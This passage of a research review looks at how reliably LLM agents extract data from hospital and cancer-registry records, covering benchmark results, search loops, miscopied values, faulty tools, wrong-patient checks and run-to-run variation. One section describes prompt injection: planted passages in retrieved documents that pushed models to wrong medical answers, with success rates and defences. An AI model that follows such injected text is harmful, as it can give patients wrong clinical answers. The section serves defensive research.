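The better a model did without the agent, the less the agent added, even though only the agent had the protocols. Gemma 4 with ordinary iterative RAG also scored higher than gpt-oss-120b with the full agent. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital with a strong model shouldn't assume it will get the 4-point gain. The agent is also slower. With gpt-oss-120b, it took a median of 21 seconds per question, compared with 7 for iterative RAG and 5 for reading the full record.

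The team also ran the systems unchanged on 89 questions about 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified US hospital records. The agent scored 84.9%, iterative RAG with the protocols 84.2%, single-pass RAG 79.2%, ordinary iterative RAG 77.9% and full-record reading 74.1%. Protocols from a German hospital seemed to help with English records, but with only 20 patients, the confidence intervals of all the systems overlap.

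### How serious the Munich errors were

A senior haematologist reviewed the 115 answers that differed from the reference in the agent's worst run, where it scored 77.8%. In 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the agent was right and the reference wrong. Six answers were partly correct, and two runs produced no usable output. That left 57 errors, or 12.2% of the 469 questions. The haematologist judged that 33 of the 57 were clinically significant, meaning that a clinician who relied on the answer would be expected to make a different decision.

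Leaving aside differences of wording and similar cases, the oncologists had disagreed with each other on 64 questions (13.6%), about as often as the agent erred. But only 12 of the 64 disagreements (19%) were clinically significant, compared with 33 of the agent's 57 errors (58%). The agent therefore made clinically significant errors in 7.0% of its answers, while the oncologists had clinically significant disagreements on 2.6% of the questions.

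Even this comparison favors the agent, because each disagreement involves two oncologists. If only one was wrong each time, a single oncologist made an error on about 7% of the questions on average, and a serious one on about 1.3%. These figures leave out mistakes that both oncologists made. The 11 wrong reference answers suggest that this happened occasionally, but not often enough to raise the oncologists' rate of serious errors to the agent's.

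Serious errors were about as common on easy questions as on hard ones. They affected 7.0% of lookups, 6.7% of questions about several documents or dates, and 7.8% of criteria questions. The agent made fewer errors overall on lookups, but 14 of those 19 errors were serious. For example, a wrong answer about whether a patient has had a donor stem-cell transplant could by itself change treatment.

The haematologist who graded the errors knew which answers came from the agent, and had also drafted the questions and settled the experts' disagreements. A second oncologist regraded 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the first grades. The two agreed closely on a three-level severity scale (kappa 0.80), so the grading does not seem to depend on one person's view.

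Two reviewers also checked whether the cited documents supported the agent's answers. They sampled 48 answers that matched the reference and 48 that did not. The documents fully supported all the matching answers, but also 26 of the mismatched ones. Some of those 26 were probably right, since the haematologist had found many mismatches defensible. A reviewer who read only the cited passages would find it hard to catch the rest.

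Of the 22 answers without full support, 18 had none. In 15 of those 18, the search had missed the relevant document, and in the other three the agent had retrieved it but not used it. According to Moll and colleagues, missed documents caused most of the errors on lookups, while errors on criteria questions tended to arise when the agent had the evidence but combined it wrongly. Better search would therefore mainly help with lookups.

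### Melanoma records and a weak baseline

*HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest score on a large collection of cancer records. Triomics, a New York company, built the system, and the oncology data company Ontada helped with data access and clinical checks. Nine of the ten researchers work for Triomics or Ontada.

The researchers had records of 2,250 melanoma patients from hundreds of institutions, with about 180 documents per patient, half of them scanned. Trained abstractors had already extracted the data by hand. The researchers developed the system on half of the patients and tested it on the other 1,125. With GPT-4o and other models from 2024, the system reached an average F1 of 0.93 across 103 fields.

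HARMON-E is described as agentic, but unlike the Essen and Munich agents, it follows steps that its developers set in advance for each kind of field. For drugs, the software searches for relevant passages, a model lists the drugs they mention, and a second prompt asks for the dates and doses of each one. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and resolve conflicts. Because the model does not decide what to look up next, the score is better evidence that a carefully designed pipeline works than that the loop helps.

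The comparison system was a single GPT-4o prompt, which scored 0.74. However, the researchers cut each patient's notes to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what GPT-4o can take in. It could not extract facts from the text that was cut, so its recall of 71% is unsurprising. A more informative test was switching off HARMON-E's fixed rules, which lowered its F1 from 0.93 to 0.86. Recall barely changed, but precision fell from 94% to 82%, so ordinary software was responsible for much of the system's precision.

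Dates were difficult here too. F1 for the date of a recurrence was 0.77, or about 0.89 when errors of up to 14 days were allowed. For the date a drug treatment ended, it was 0.85, or about 0.92 when errors of up to 7 days were allowed. The system's dates were often close, which may be enough for some uses.

Abstractors also reviewed 13,609 values from difficult cases, the patients whose results differed most from the earlier manual data. They approved 94.1% without changes, corrected 1.7% and added 4.2% that the system had missed. Omissions were more than twice as common as wrong values.

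Models without a loop have the same trouble with dates. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, gave five models a single prompt with selected reports for each of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, closely followed by gpt-oss-120b, the model used in Munich. The best models reached an F1 of about 0.8 on fields such as tumour stage. They gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, but their dates were within 30 days about 85% of the time.

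That 55% is not comparable with the 92% of returned dates that the Essen physicians accepted, so the gap is not evidence that the loop helps. The North Carolina models had to reproduce the exact date a registrar had chosen, while the Essen physicians could accept any date the record supported. The fields also differed.

### Counting is a job for software

The case for a tool is much clearer when a question about records requires arithmetic. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tables of emergency visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The tables had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. In the harder task, a model had to count the visits that met several conditions, including at least one exclusion.

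The researchers tried three methods. In direct prompting, the model read the table and gave a number. In the reasoning condition, it first worked through the table in writing. In the tool condition, it wrote a short Python program, which software then ran on the table.

GPT-4o got 49.4% of the harder counts right when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned in writing. Even with reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest, which had only 25 rows. With Python, it was nearly perfect. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model that scored 35.8% with written reasoning, was also nearly perfect with Python. Each model was tested on only 50 queries with Python, compared with 1,250 in each of the other conditions, so occasional failures could have gone undetected.

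A model also has to format its tool calls correctly. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest on the harder task with written reasoning, at 85.8%, but in the tool condition 98% of its responses were in a format the software could not use. Three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 failed this way 34% to 50% of the time. An agent in a loop could have seen the error and tried again, but the models in this study had only one attempt. The models tested are also old by now.

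In the Munich ablation, however, removing the calculators for staging scores made no difference to the overall result. Apparently the model can check three or four blood values against thresholds by itself but needs a tool to keep count across 25 rows.

### Results from newer models

Privacy rules kept the Munich team from testing the strongest commercial models, and Essen's agent also ran on a local model. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues were able to use Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six other models on de-identified notes from 68 Stanford patients in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026). The median patient had 400 notes.

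The questions were ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. A model generated the questions and reference answers from the records, and 508 questions remained after physicians checked both. An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) measured how many of the facts in each reference answer a system had reported.

Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the best result, reporting 78% of the facts when given as many recent notes as would fit in its prompt. Searching as an agent instead lowered its score by 8 points and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 4 points. Across the models tested, agentic search did not improve on a single semantic search, which also used far fewer tokens than reading the recent notes.

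The systems rarely made things up. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts they reported. Their main failing was leaving facts out. The reference answers contained a median of five facts and as many as 21, so an agent that stopped at a plausible answer would lose points for the facts it had missed. That may explain why the loop hurt performance, although Cahoon and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Some of the missing facts may also reflect disagreement about what belongs in an answer, since scoring against a single reference answer understated the models' performance.

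Other recent studies are more favourable to the loop. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compares an agent that can search in several rounds with a version that has the same tools but must make all its calls at once. The single-round version did little better than a model given a preselected part of the record in its prompt. In one case, the full agent found a blood thinner and an order for a CT scan in its first round. It then requested the scan report, which showed a large bleed in the brain, and correctly predicted that the patient would get a drug to reverse the blood thinner.

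The agent's gains in that study depended on record length. It did no better than the prompts on records below 30,000 tokens. Above 250,000 tokens, it beat the full-record prompt by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, and that prompt could hold at most 100,000 tokens of the record.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) tests decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology. An agent averaged 64.2% on it across three Qwen3.5 models, compared with 58.9% for single-pass RAG, but used about eight times as many tokens.

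The loop lets an agent work through a problem in several steps and choose what to read, and *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) measures these two effects separately. Its patient records are invented, so it is weaker evidence about real ones. The researchers compared a single prompt containing the relevant parts of the chart, an agent that started with the same material, and an agent that had to find its own evidence. Diagnosis was the only task where the agent that found its own evidence beat the single prompt with all three models. With GPT 5.3, its F1 was 0.137 higher, and at least 0.10 of that gain came from choosing what to read.

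The loop therefore seems to help most when the record is too long to read at once, or when one result determines what to look for next. It helps least, and may do harm, when the record is short or when the answer must list everything relevant. This matters for registries because many of their fields are simple lookups and some of the hardest require complete lists.

The task is still hard for newer models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests sixteen models as agents that answer audit questions about a patient record. The correct answer can be "yes", "no", "insufficient evidence" or "ambiguous evidence". Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.703, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.666. Opus 5 scored 0.762 when the correct answer was "yes", but 0.667 when evidence was insufficient and 0.667 when it was ambiguous. The gap was much wider for some other models, such as Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored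 0.738 on "yes" questions and 0.353 when evidence was insufficient.

### The main results side by side

The scores in this table do not rank the systems, because the tasks and reference standards differ too much.

| Study | Task | Model | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çinar-Koraş and colleagues, June 2026 | 74 registry fields for 99 lymphoma patients | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | One physician accepts or rejects each value | 96.5% accepted; dates 84.3%, tables 79.8%; no comparison without the loop |
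| Moll and colleagues, October 2026 | 469 questions about 100 myeloma patients | gpt-oss-120b | Two oncologists, with a senior haematologist settling disagreements | Agent 80.1%; full record 75.8%; iterative RAG 75.7%, or 79.0% with the agent's protocols |
| Gupta and colleagues, December 2025 | 103 fields for 1,125 melanoma patients | GPT-4o and other 2024 models | Existing data from trained abstractors | F1 0.93 for a fixed pipeline; 0.74 for one shortened prompt |
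| Fuchs and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight registry fields for 5,939 cancer patients | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four open models | Hospital cancer registry | No loop; F1 about 0.8 at best; exact dates about 55% |
| Klang and colleagues, May 2026 | Counting emergency visits in tables | GPT-4o (one of nine models) | Answers computed by software | Harder counts: direct 49.4%, reasoning 77.4%, Python nearly perfect |
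| Cahoon and colleagues, September 2026 | 508 admission questions about 68 patients | Claude Opus 4.7 (one of nine models) | Generated answers that physicians checked | 78% of facts from recent notes; 8 points lower as an agent |

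## Where do errors enter, and what happens when tools or records are faulty?

An agent can return a wrong value because the record is badly organised, the agent searched in the wrong place, it miscopied what it found, or the software between it and the record failed. Each cause needs a different repair. For example, most of the lookup errors in Munich came from missed documents, which better reasoning would not fix.

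### Documents with unreliable labels

The Essen team gave up filtering documents by date, hospital stay and category because these labels were unreliable. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues measured how unreliable the labels were in the records of 10,000 patients, which contained about 1.2 million unique documents.

Duplicates made up 33.5% of the median patient's documents and 54.6% for the patient with the highest share. Only 27.8% of documents had a unique identifier and 0.52% had a link to a related document, so the team's software had to find duplicates by comparing the documents' contents. Duplicates matter because a search returns a limited number of passages. If five of them are the same sentence from five copies of a letter, there is less room for a report that contradicts it.

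Filtering documents by hospital stay is difficult in Essen because documents link only to an administrative case, which can include several stays. A single case held 47.5% of the median patient's documents, so choosing a case may barely narrow the search. Filtering by the dates of the case is worse, because 56.5% of the linked documents had a date outside that period, with a median gap of 14 days. Some of these dates may be legitimate, for example when a doctor finished a letter after the patient went home, but a date filter would still exclude the letter.

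Dates in record systems are often wrong. Across 15,142 documents, the system's date matched the date in the text for 58.8% and was more than a day off for 36.5%. The true match rate is probably lower, because when the software found no recognizable date in the text, it reused the system's date and counted this as a match. Taking the date from a different timestamp did not help. Corrupt timestamps made one patient's history appear to span 739,726 days, or about 2,000 years.

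Suppose an agent looks for the invented lymphoma patient's scan of 12 September 2023 and limits its search to September. If the system dates the report to October, the filter removes it before the search compares any text. The agent may then find only the clinic letter with "progression 11/2023", and nothing in the results shows that a better document exists. A second filter for radiology reports could also exclude the report, since the Essen records use more than 1,000 document categories, many of which differ only in wording. Filters can only remove documents, so adding more unreliable ones makes the search miss more.

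The Essen team therefore let its agent search the whole record by meaning and preview each document through the passages most relevant to the query. This kind of search tends to favour very short fragments, such as a heading or a single table cell, so the team multiplied each fragment's similarity score by *p*(*ℓ*) = ⅔ × min(*ℓ*/40, 1) + ⅓, where *ℓ* is its length in characters. A fragment of 10 characters keeps half its score, and one of 40 or more keeps all of it. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues did not report how many answers the agent had missed because of the filters or how many the new search recovered. Other hospitals may also label their documents better.

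### Searches that go in circles

An agent can waste steps even with a good search tool. *AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 19 tools and up to 100 turns to work through real US hospital records. The agents had to predict what came next for a patient, such as diagnoses or laboratory tests, by choosing from a fixed list. This task is harder than extraction, so the scores are not comparable with extraction scores, but the agents search the record in much the same way. The researchers sorted the failures into six types.

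| Failure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Repeated call | The same tool with identical inputs five turns in a row |
| Single-tool loop | The same tool with nearly identical inputs ten turns in a row |
| Cyclic loop | Nearly identical calls more than 15 times in one run |
| Tool misuse | A call to a tool that does not exist, or with inputs it does not accept |
| Skipped lookup | No search of the list of permitted answers |
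| No prediction | No usable answer at the end of the run |

Two inputs count as nearly identical if 2*K* / (|*P*<sub>1</sub>| + |*P*<sub>2</sub>|) is above 0.95, where *K* is the number of matching characters and |*P*<sub>1</sub>| and |*P*<sub>2</sub>| are the lengths of the inputs. Two 40-character queries that differ in one character score 0.975. An agent that steps through a record one day at a time would therefore soon produce inputs that count as nearly identical.

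Skipped lookups and repeated steps were the main problems in the failed runs. A registry agent skips a lookup if, for example, it returns a reasonable name for a lymphoma without checking which names the form allows. Repetition has more to do with memory, because some systems save space by replacing earlier steps with a summary, and the agent has to search again for any detail the summary leaves out. In the diagnosis task, agents with such summaries often used all 100 turns. Summarizing lowered the average F1 of Grok-4.1-fast, a fairly strong model, from 0.250 to 0.224 across all tasks.

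Liao and colleagues got better results by keeping the full history and adding a summary that the model rewrote every ten turns. This raised the score for Grok-4.1-fast to 0.261 and made most runs in the diagnosis task much shorter, typically 20 to 40 turns. A hospital can look for such loops in its own logs by applying the first three definitions in the table, because they don't require knowing the right answer.

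Giving an agent too many tasks at once can be just as harmful. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. Its accuracy was 73.1% with five tasks and 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating agent passed each task to a separate worker agent, accuracy was 90.6% with five tasks and 65.3% with 80. The Essen agent also handles each field separately, which seems wise for a 74-field form.

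An agent can also stop searching too early. All sixteen systems in *CliniCARE-Bench* gave a definite answer more often than the evidence allowed.

### Malformed calls and miscopied values

In Essen, the data format caused some tool calls to fail. The software at first gave the model each patient's metadata in JSON, which uses nested brackets and quotation marks. For certain patients, the model then wrote malformed tool calls every time, so retrying would not have helped. The team suspects that particular structures in those patients' data interfered with the model's calls. Switching to Markdown, a simpler text format, eliminated the failures. A pilot without any of these patients would not have revealed the problem.

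The best measurements of copying errors come from clinical trial protocols, not patient records. A protocol sets out how a trial will run and who may join it (the eligibility criteria). In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on nine models to turn protocols with a median length of 122 pages into structured data. With one exception, the seven strongest agents opened at least 84.8% of the pages they needed on every task. Yet the best F1 score for the eligibility criteria was 87.8%.

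Most errors occurred after the agent had found the right page. Of the runs with an error in the eligibility criteria, 88% failed mainly because the agent did not copy the text faithfully. The nine agents together changed a comparison sign in 167 near-verbatim copies and a number in 308. One agent wrote "> 100 meters" where the protocol had "≥ 100 meters", which would exclude a person who can walk exactly 100 metres.

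These 475 changes are rare relative to the amount of copying. The 134 protocols contained 3,974 criteria, so the nine agents had almost 36,000 chances to make such a mistake and made one about once in 75. But a protocol has about 30 criteria, so there were roughly four changes for every ten runs. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, found the errors by comparing the output with the reference, so the counts may not be exact.

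Scanned pages made copying harder. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent on this task, had an F1 of 84.6% on protocols whose criteria were readable only as images and 89.1% on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run inside a hospital, had an F1 of 43.8% on the image-only protocols and 77.1% on the rest. A hospital that uses a small local model on old scanned letters should therefore test the model on those letters separately.

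Lin and colleagues recovered part of the loss with an audit. After the agent wrote a draft, a fresh session of the same model compared it with the protocol and listed errors with their page numbers, and the agent corrected them. With Qwen3.8-27B, up to two rounds of auditing raised F1 on eligibility criteria from 72.2% to 82.3%. The audit made no difference to how well agents named the disease under study, because they tended to choose the wrong condition rather than miscopy the right one.

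A record agent could make the same kind of mistake by entering a laboratory result of "<5" as "5". But short values are probably easier to copy than whole sentences, and the Essen physicians accepted 98.1% of the numbers their agent returned.

### When the tools fail

Hospital software has outages, delays and updates. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied their effects by breaking agents' tools in a simulated record system (*MedToolFault and MedGuard*). MedToolFault is a test with six kinds of fault, and MedGuard is a program that checks what passes between the agent and its tools.

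| Fault | What the agent receives | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | An error, because the system no longer accepts a search term | Looks up the current term and corrects the request |
| Temporary outage | An error | Retries a limited number of times |
| Outdated or incomplete data | An old value or part of the history | Reads the main source again, including any further pages |
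| Wrong patient | Another patient's entries | Checks the patient reference and reads the right record |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result that differs from the final one | Keeps results marked as final, amended or corrected |
| Unclear write | A timeout after an attempt to save an entry | Compares the record before and after to see whether the entry is there |

The researchers tested nine configurations of eight small open models on 255 tasks, 60 of which required the agent to write to the record. A run counted as a success only if the agent answered correctly, made the required changes to the record, and made no forbidden ones. On tasks that a configuration could solve without faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults.

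MedGuard raised the success rate on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on gained the most. Across all 255 tasks, this model succeeded 87.8% of the time without faults, 44.8% with faults, and 88.6% with faults when MedGuard was used.

These failure rates do not predict how often an agent would fail in a hospital, because the researchers decided how often each fault occurred. The largest of the eight models has only 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may recover better by themselves.

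Telling agents what to check was less effective than using MedGuard. In a follow-up with four models, some agents received a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each write. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 70.0% of the runs with faults without help, 69.4% with the checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. Two other models also did clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist, but Llama-3.1-8B did not.

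The gains were smaller in the test closest to record extraction. Zhan and colleagues also ran 100 questions that require only reading, taken from the FHIR benchmark by Lee and colleagues, with five faults each. GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly in 133 of the 500 runs without help, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard. Qwen3.5-9B also improved, but the other two models showed no clear gain. MedGuard was not clearly better than the checklist for any of the four models, so a team whose agent only reads records should not expect the large gains of the main test.

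MedGuard's benefit is clearer when an agent enters data. If the system saves an entry but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again will create a duplicate. In 60 such runs, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with a simple retry rule, five with no rule, and none with MedGuard. In a cancer registry, such a duplicate could appear as a second course of treatment that the patient never had.

The checks also caused new problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, the number of runs with a forbidden change rose from 125 to 174 out of 202, although with Gemma-3-12B it fell from 67 to 5. When a saved entry took a moment to become visible, all four models in the follow-up failed all 60 runs. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B's successes dropped from 481 to 297 out of 732. Judging from the logs, this was probably because MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent lacked the information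 to correct its invalid request and kept resending it.

### The wrong patient

An agent can copy a value accurately from a record that belongs to another patient. Another study from Klang's group, *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, tested whether agents notice such mismatches. Its agents copied diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records and could enter "UNKNOWN" if they were uncertain. Each batch held ten visits by one patient, but in some batches the researchers had altered one visit by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the age.

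The agents rarely noticed mismatches. GPT-4.1 flagged a completely swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat identified no mismatches, although it left out a response in 12.6% of cases. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

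These models are old by now, but this task need not depend on a model, because ordinary software can compare two record numbers exactly. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* recommends fixed checks of this kind before an agent acts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives examples of such rules, which software enforces regardless of what the model writes. The rules block any request for clinical data that lacks a patient identifier. If a search matches several patients, they block everything except further patient searches until only one patient remains. They also require the agent to restate the patient's name and date of birth and wait for confirmation before it writes anything.

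These rules ensure that the agent opens the right record, but they can't detect another patient's scan report that someone filed in it by mistake. To catch that, the software would also have to compare the name and birth date in each document's text with the patient's. Scanned documents make this harder, because the software may misread the name.

### Text that works as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the patient record as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. In prompt injection, someone inserts text into the model's input to change what it does. The inserted text may contain a command, or it may look like an ordinary clinical opinion. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, covers injections in the user's request and in documents that the system retrieves. Injections in retrieved documents are more relevant to record agents,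 which read letters and reports from many sources.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, took 591 medical exam questions and added a passage to each that argued for a particular wrong answer. With no defence, the passage changed a correct answer to that wrong one in 22% to 29% of cases for systems built on Qwen3.8-27B and in 52% to 61% for those built on Llama-3.3-70B. Having several agents discuss the question gave no consistent protection, because all of them had read the same inserted text.

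The best existing defence, a program that finds and removes inserted text, lowered the attack's success rate to between 10% and 24%. It tended to miss passages that read like normal clinical notes. When the researchers then asked the models that had followed a passage to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases.

Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result. A model first separates the findings in the record, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the system's answer, a second step checks all the judgments against the findings alone. The software removes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again. This reduced the attack success rate to 4–7% and changed accuracy on questions without an attack by at most 0.4 points. The defence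 worked less well on free-text recommendations from *MPIB*, where the share of harmful answers fell from about 27–33% to 12–20%.

The defence would probably protect an extraction agent less well. Many extracted fields are findings, such as a date or a blood value, and a false finding would enter the evidence that the defence treats as reliable. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) makes the general point that retrieved sources protect against invented answers only if the agent can tell which sources to trust. A hospital can at least limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. If it can read one patient's record and return values to a reviewer, but cannot write to the record or send messages, it has few ways to carry out a harmful instruction.

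### How step errors compound

Small error rates compound over a run. If an answer depends on *n* steps, the probability that all of them succeed is *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*, where each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did. The lymphoma example had five steps. If each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98<sup>5</sup>). A run with ten such steps succeeds about 82% of the time.

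This estimate is too low if the agent can recover from mistakes. If later steps catch and correct half of the errors, each step leaves an uncorrected error 1% of the time, and the run succeeds about 95% of the time. A run can also succeed even if some steps fail. In the lymphoma example, the query for blood values could have failed without changing the date.

The estimate can also be too high if a team tests each step separately, because the model then gets a short, clean input. By the fifth step of a real run, the input includes everything the agent has read so far. The repeated searches in *AGENTEHR* suggest that a step may be less reliable under those conditions.

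The result also changes when errors share a cause. Suppose 2% of records are unreadable scans, and every step fails on those records but succeeds on all the others. Each step still has a 98% success rate, but now 98% of runs succeed instead of 90%. However, checking helps much less. A second check that misses 10% of errors, independently of the first attempt, cuts a 2% error rate to 0.2%. If the check relies on the same unreadable scans, the rate may stay at 2%.

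One mistake can also cause many others. Lin and colleagues found that misreading one merged table cell could shift every later entry on the page. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record at the start could get all 74 fields of a form wrong.

*PhysicianBench* describes a run in which one misreading led to several later errors. The patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone because they lack the signal to make more. The agent retrieved the right entries but misread a raised hormone level as proof of the primary form, in which the glands themselves are damaged. It then recommended a drug that is not indicated for the secondary form and can raise blood pressure, and it repeated the wrong diagnosis in the final note. It also mentioned an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never ordered it. Correcting the misreading would probably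 have fixed the diagnosis, the drug and the note, but not the missing referral.

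## Does an agent give the same answer twice?

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines *repeatability* as agreement between runs under identical conditions, and *reproducibility* as agreement under conditions that differ in a planned way, such as a different user. Repeatability matters whenever a hospital has to rerun an extraction, for example after a software failure. If the second run dates the lymphoma patient's progression to November instead of September, at least one date is wrong, and the hospital can't tell which from the runs alone.

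### Why runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities using *p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The agent takes the top-scoring action 64% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so every run should be the same.

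The runs often still differ because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times of day.

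When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The study covered four small models at temperature zero, on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with less than 2 points for the two models that don't reason at length. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on these problems.

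A hospital that runs its own model can prevent much of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers clinical extraction, recommends running the model locally, fixing its version and logging every prompt. With a commercial service, the hospital cannot control the batches and may not know when the model changes. In either case, the record itself may change between two runs if a new letter or laboratory result arrives.

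### How an early difference spreads

A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent searches for, and the agent bases its next step on the results. If a second run of the lymphoma example began by searching for "second-line treatment" instead of "lymphoma progression", the agent might find the clinic letter but not the scan report, and answer November.

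Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much an agent's actions vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using a ReAct loop at a temperature of 0.7. Over the ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Llama's runs had split by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs split early and 85.8% where they split later. Harder questions may cause both early splits and wrong answers, so this gap doesn't prove that the splits caused the errors.

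In a smaller test, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero made the agents more repeatable but barely changed the accuracy of any of the four models. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence every time, but GPT-5 and Llama still varied.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), six models repeated 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. They usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs they gave those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. When two runs differed, the difference began in the first two steps 60% of the time.

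Varying inputs did not predict failure in that study, but this may not hold for patient records. The office tools were simulated, and small changes in wording often made no difference, whereas the wording of a record search can determine which documents are returned. Yagubyan also found that inputs were less consistent when the request was vague (0.52) than when it was specific (0.72). This result is more likely to apply to patient records, so a clearer field definition may make an extraction agent more repeatable.

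### Three measures and two agents

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of succeeding on a given task. Three measures describe what happens over several runs, each averaged over all tasks:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.
- pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, or *p<sup>k</sup>*.
- Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

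pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful run, as a test suite can for computer code. In record extraction nobody knows which run is right without checking the record, so pass^k is more informative.

Two hypothetical agents extract one value from each of 1,000 records, both with 90% accuracy. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of error on every record in every run. The steady agent gets the same 100 records wrong in every run.

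| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one run | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Records that only one of two runs gets right | 180 | 0 |
| Errors in the first run that are also errors in the second | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If a hospital runs the erratic agent twice and compares the answers, at least 90 of the first run's 100 errors will be in records where the answers differ. The same comparison reveals none of the steady agent's errors, because that agent gives the same wrong answers both times. Comparing runs can therefore detect errors only if the errors are at least partly random.

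Real agents make both kinds of error. In Mehta's study, 5.5% to 10% of questions had a wrong majority answer even though the agent took at most two different paths in ten runs. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Claude was more accurate than Llama, but rerunning it would have exposed a smaller share of its mistakes.

Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs. Estimating *p* from *K* runs raises the expected score by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

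### The Princeton reliability study

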